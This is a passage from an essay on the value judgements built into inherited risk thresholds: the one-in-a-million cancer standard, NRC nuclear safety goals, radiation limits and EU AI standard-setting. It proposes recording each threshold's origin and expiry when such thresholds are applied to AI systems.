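In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed how early such choices arise. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 disagreed about how many contained tumours caused by dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Classing doubtful slides as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while classing them as healthy tissue risks leaving people exposed. The pathologists had to deal with the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a probability.

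An engineer modelling the stall-prevention network would face the same choice. Suppose the records contain 2,000 sensor failures, and in two of them ice may also have affected the second sensor. If the engineer counts both as shared failures, the rate is 1 in 1,000, which was enough to put the design at ten times the aviation limit. If the engineer counts neither, the design may use only a quarter of its allowance.

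How analysts define the hazard also matters. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of chlorine pollution. Analysts can assess a narrow class of compounds such as dioxins, or treat thousands of chlorine compounds as one risk. The Academies also cite 1970s comparisons of coal and nuclear power that left out the option of slowing growth in energy demand.

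These arguments don't let engineers choose whatever answer they like. Douglas thinks values should influence how much evidence people require but never replace evidence. A standard can settle some choices in advance, as the FAA's list of approved probabilities does. But somebody has to make the remaining choices for each new system, and you can't tell who made them from the inherited threshold.

### One in a million

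American agencies often treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as acceptable. In 1991 the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly asked government agencies, environmental groups and two former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) where the number came from. None could point to a source, and one federal official said she shouldn't be asking.

Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced the 10-6 standard to a cancer scare over cranberries in 1959. The government needed a definition of "safe" to work out how many laboratory animals a chemical's safety test required. In a 1961 paper, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute assumed, for the sake of discussion, that a risk of one in 100 million was safe. Mantel later told Kelly that they "just pulled it out of a hat."

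The FDA adopted that figure in a 1973 proposal on residues of animal drugs in meat, then changed it to one in a million in the final rule of 1977. The agency had asked for public comment on the threshold and received two comments.

*When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (Rodricks, 2019) makes the change look less arbitrary. Rodricks worked at the FDA at the time and recalls long discussions with its chief lawyer, Peter Hutt, who proposed the limit of one in a million. This limit was 100 times looser, but Hutt paired it with a more cautious way of estimating risk, because the method from the 1961 paper could not reliably give an upper bound at low doses. Anyone who later used the limit with a different method of calculation adopted only part of that decision.

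The FDA used one in a million to mean a risk so close to zero that regulators could ignore it, and also stated that the figure was not an acceptable level of residues. Officials later applied the number to pesticides and hazardous waste sites, and many began to treat it as the most risk anyone should accept. Kelly compares this misuse to taking one mile an hour, the speed at which a car is practically standing still, and making it the speed limit for a motorway.

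The EPA did not treat one in a million as a uniform limit. Its 1990 rules for hazardous waste made the figure a "point of departure", with a usual range up to 1 in 10,000. For air pollution, the National Academies report that the EPA responded to a 1987 court ruling by saying that a risk of about 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, but that as many people as possible should face no more than one in a million. Kelly cites a review of 132 federal decisions that found regulators accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000 in practice.

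Kelly concludes that a one-in-a-million cancer risk is an unsuitable standard for waste sites because meeting it is rarely worth the cost. A number with an arbitrary origin can still be right for a particular site, so the history doesn't establish that conclusion, but it does show how a caveat can get lost. Lehman and Fitzhugh, two earlier toxicologists, were more modest about their own rule of thumb, the hundredfold safety factor for food additives. *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*, a collection of notes on these histories, quotes them calling it "a good target but not an absolute yardstick".

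### How the United States set its nuclear safety goals

Nuclear power is a better test of whether a value judgement can be settled, because the NRC asked the question openly and spent years answering it. A 1954 law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define it. Regulators then licensed reactors for two decades without calculating the remaining risk.

NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes two early proposals that set the same limit on serious accidents but defined those accidents differently. In 1973 regulatory staff suggested that a serious accident, meaning any that exceeded certain radiation doses, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the independent committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety proposed the same figure for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized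 airliner.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the committee drafted a set of trial goals that covered much more than the probability of an accident:

- Each risk had an upper limit and a stricter goal. For delayed cancer deaths, these were 10 and 2 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. The committee put deaths from a coal plant's pollution at 10 to 200 for the same output.
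- Operators would have to keep improving safety at a cost of up to $1 million per cancer death avoided and $5 million per early death.
- Large accidents counted for more. The committee raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so one accident that killed 1,000 people counted as much as about 4,000 single deaths.

The committee also discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies, but it proposed no limits because it had no sound basis for choosing them.

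The NRC's final policy of 1986 was simpler. It set two limits on the risk to people who live near a plant:

risk of prompt death from a reactor accident ≤ 0.001 × risk of death from all other accidents

risk of fatal cancer from the plant ≤ 0.001 × risk of fatal cancer from all other causes

About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits therefore came to about 5 in 10 million per year for prompt deaths and 2 in a million per year for cancer deaths.

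The 0.1 percent was an explicit value judgement, not the result of a calculation, and people could dispute it before it took effect. The NRC held workshops, invited comments and tried out the goals for two years before adopting them. Many commenters from the industry wanted 1 percent. The NRC kept 0.1 percent because it considered an increase of that size insignificant, but it did not claim that anything larger would be significant.

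Because the limit is tied to other risks, it can loosen when they rise. Accidental deaths in the United States rose to about 68 per 100,000 people in 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated the first limit from that figure, reactors would be allowed to cause over a third more prompt deaths than in 1986, although nobody had decided that reactors should be more dangerous.

The goals also have a narrow purpose. The NRC notes that the policy is not a regulation, although it influences many regulatory decisions, and that it does not cover the environment or worker protection. Neither of the goals' limits counts people who lose their homes. The 2011 Fukushima disaster forced more than 150,000 people to leave, and authorities attributed over 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness. An AI that inherited only the limit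 on prompt deaths could treat a similar disaster as harmless.

Other countries have reached different judgements. Behrens and Özcan give the American threshold for damage to a reactor's core as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the French one as 1 in 100,000. Britain relies less on numbers and requires operators to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. A developer who wants to inherit "the nuclear standard" therefore has to choose a country, and that choice alone can change the limit tenfold.

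### The reopening of radiation limits

Radiation limits depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. American regulators have long used this model to justify keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limit. Critics argue that the evidence for harm at very low doses is weak and that the precautions cost too much. In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected three petitions to abandon the model, which seemed to settle the matter at the time.

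In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA. In the executive order, he called them flawed and criticized the agency for guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the economic and geopolitical consequences. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and eighteen, until November 2026, to finish them. In January 2026 the Department of Energy moved to drop ALARA from its own radiation rules.

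The same limit can permit different things depending on the model used to predict harm. Suppose an accident exposes a million people to 10 millisieverts each, about three years' worth of natural background radiation. With the usual estimate of a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the linear model predicts 500 deaths. A model in which doses below 100 millisieverts do no harm predicts none. An AI could therefore fail a specification based on the NRC's limit on cancer deaths under the first model and pass it under the second.

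The dispute is partly scientific and partly about values. Better studies could show how dangerous 10 millisieverts is, but not how much a country should spend to avoid an uncertain risk or who should get the benefit of the doubt. An elected president and people who live near reactors both have a claim to reopen those questions. A developer who copied the American rules in early 2025 would have inherited a judgement that the government was about to revise.

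The existing limits were also inconsistent with one another. This table converts four of them to an approximate added cancer risk over 70 years.

| American limit | Added lifetime risk |
|---|---|
| FDA threshold for drug residues in meat | 1 in a million |
| EPA guide for the person most exposed to air pollution | 100 in a million |
| NRC safety goal for cancer deaths | 140 in a million |
| NRC dose limit for the public, 1 millisievert a year | 3,500 in a million |

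The NRC figures count deaths and the others count cases of cancer, so the comparison is rough. People near nuclear plants also normally receive far less radiation than the dose limit allows. Still, a developer looking for the officially acceptable cancer risk could choose among numbers that differ by a factor of 3,500, each backed by a federal agency.

### Three separate claims

People who call a standard settled may mean that someone has already made the value judgement, that they did so legitimately, or that the judgement covers the new use. Each claim needs its own evidence.

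| Claim | Evidence needed | Where that evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody made the judgement | A record that they weighed the harm against costs or alternatives | One day in ten years, which Watchorn recommended without explaining why |
| They made it legitimately | Legal authority, a real chance for people at risk to object, and published reasons | One in a million, which drew two public comments |
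| It covers the new use | A match in the harm, the people exposed, the alternatives and the surrounding rules | One in a million, once officials applied it to waste sites |

One claim can be true without the others. A parliament could legitimately adopt a standard of one day in ten years without any calculation. A company's consultants could carefully weigh every cost and benefit and have no authority to impose the result. The first two claims are largely true of the nuclear safety goals, but those goals would not cover an AI whose worst failure would make a region uninhabitable.

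The developer can usually check the first claim in an archive. The second requires evidence about who took part, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence if few people knew about the number. The third needs a new assessment for every use.

### Standards bodies and public authority

Legitimacy is a particular problem when private organisations write the standards. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow an approved European standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards bodies, write most of these standards. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the act's real rule-making would happen in standard-setting. Industry has the money and experience to take part, but consumer and civil rights groups often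 don't, and the European Parliament cannot veto a standard.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt make a related case in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). Anyone writing a standard on fairness or transparency faces hard moral questions. If technical committees answer them, they make political choices without a democratic mandate. If the committees only record existing consensus, they leave the hardest choices to AI developers while giving the public a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues propose standards that require companies to test their systems and publish the results, so that people with legitimate authority can make the choices locally.

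Defenders can reply that public authorities remain in charge. The European Commission requests these standards and assesses them before giving them legal effect. Member states and the Parliament can lodge objections, and EU funding helps consumer, worker and environmental groups take part. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that such standards form part of EU law, which brings them within its jurisdiction. Legislators also lack the expertise to write detailed rules for every machine, and without a common standard each company would decide for itself.

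These replies answer the concern about authority better than the one about participation. An official who checks a standard against the law may not notice a value judgement in its method of calculation, and a charity with one delegate cannot attend every technical meeting. The criticism also applies to some decisions more than others. Under IEC 61508, regulators and the law decide what rate of harm is tolerable, such as how many ruptures a town should accept, and the standard gives a method for meeting that rate. But its committee still decides to exclude safe failures from the calculation, whatever harm they cause.

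### Inheriting a number provisionally

A compromise is to inherit the number for now, publish its origin and exclusions with the proof, and state in advance what would prompt a review. A record for an AI that schedules batteries on the British grid might look like this, with illustrative conditions.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | 3 hours of expected shortfall per year |
| Origin | Government calculation in 2013: £47,000 per megawatt divided by £17,000 per megawatt-hour |
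| Exclusions | Depth of shortfalls, who loses power, most network failures |
| Added by the developer | No shortfall deeper than 2,000 MW, with the name of whoever approved this |
| Reopen if | The same calculation gives less than 2 or more than 4 hours, the AI takes on a new task, or a serious harm occurs that the specification does not count |
| Expires | After two years |

If the cost of new capacity rose to £80,000 and the value of lost load stayed the same, the calculation would give 4.7 hours and trigger a review. The reviewers would not have to adopt that figure. They might find that consumers now depend more on electricity and that the value of lost load is also out of date.

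The approach has precedents. The NRC tried its safety goals for two years before making them final, and the EPA meant its "point of departure" for waste sites to start a discussion. The approach also fits Ammann's aims for ARIA's programme, which include tools that let people inspect where each choice in a specification came from and institutions that let them contest it. A certificate could contain the record in machine-readable form, so that an operator's system would not run the AI after the expiry date.

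The main weakness is that a caveat can get lost when a number is copied. The FDA published a caveat with its one-in-a-million figure, but officials elsewhere copied only the number. An expiry date guards against this better than a warning because the number lapses unless somebody renews it. But renewal can become a formality, especially once a company has built its business around the AI and can describe what a stricter limit would cost.

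Reopening a standard is also riskier when the regulator loosens a limit than when it tightens one. An AI that already has a margin may need no change to meet a tighter limit, but a cost-minimising AI will use the extra allowance from a looser one as soon as it receives the new specification, perhaps before anyone has checked the reasons for the change. A developer could therefore apply stricter limits at once and looser ones only after a new review. The drawback is that an overly strict limit can keep a useful system out of service, as critics of the radiation rules argue.

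Publishing a record doesn't give anyone a say in it either. The ten households on the weak line could read that the specification ignores who loses power and still have no way to change it. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for collective deliberation, and Ammann is looking for ways to combine the preferences of different groups, including bargaining methods that work with incomplete information about those preferences. Another option, proposed by Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson, is to ask people directly what level of risk they consider insignificant and base risk assessment on their answers. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, sees many strengths in the proposal but raises ten questions.

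Fischhoff and colleagues warn that people often have no settled views on unfamiliar risks, so the wording of a survey question can shape the answer, as the word "missed" may have done in the surveys of emergency doctors. Small groups that have time to question experts and hear from the people at risk could give more considered answers, but they take longer, and a developer can't convene one for every threshold.

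Provisional inheritance therefore suits an AI that does much the same job as the system the regulator had in mind, where the missing judgements are few enough to list and put to the people affected. A battery controller on the British grid could qualify if somebody with authority approved the limit on depth. If an AI creates a kind of harm no regulator has considered, the "origin" entry in the record would be blank, and people would have to choose the limit themselves.
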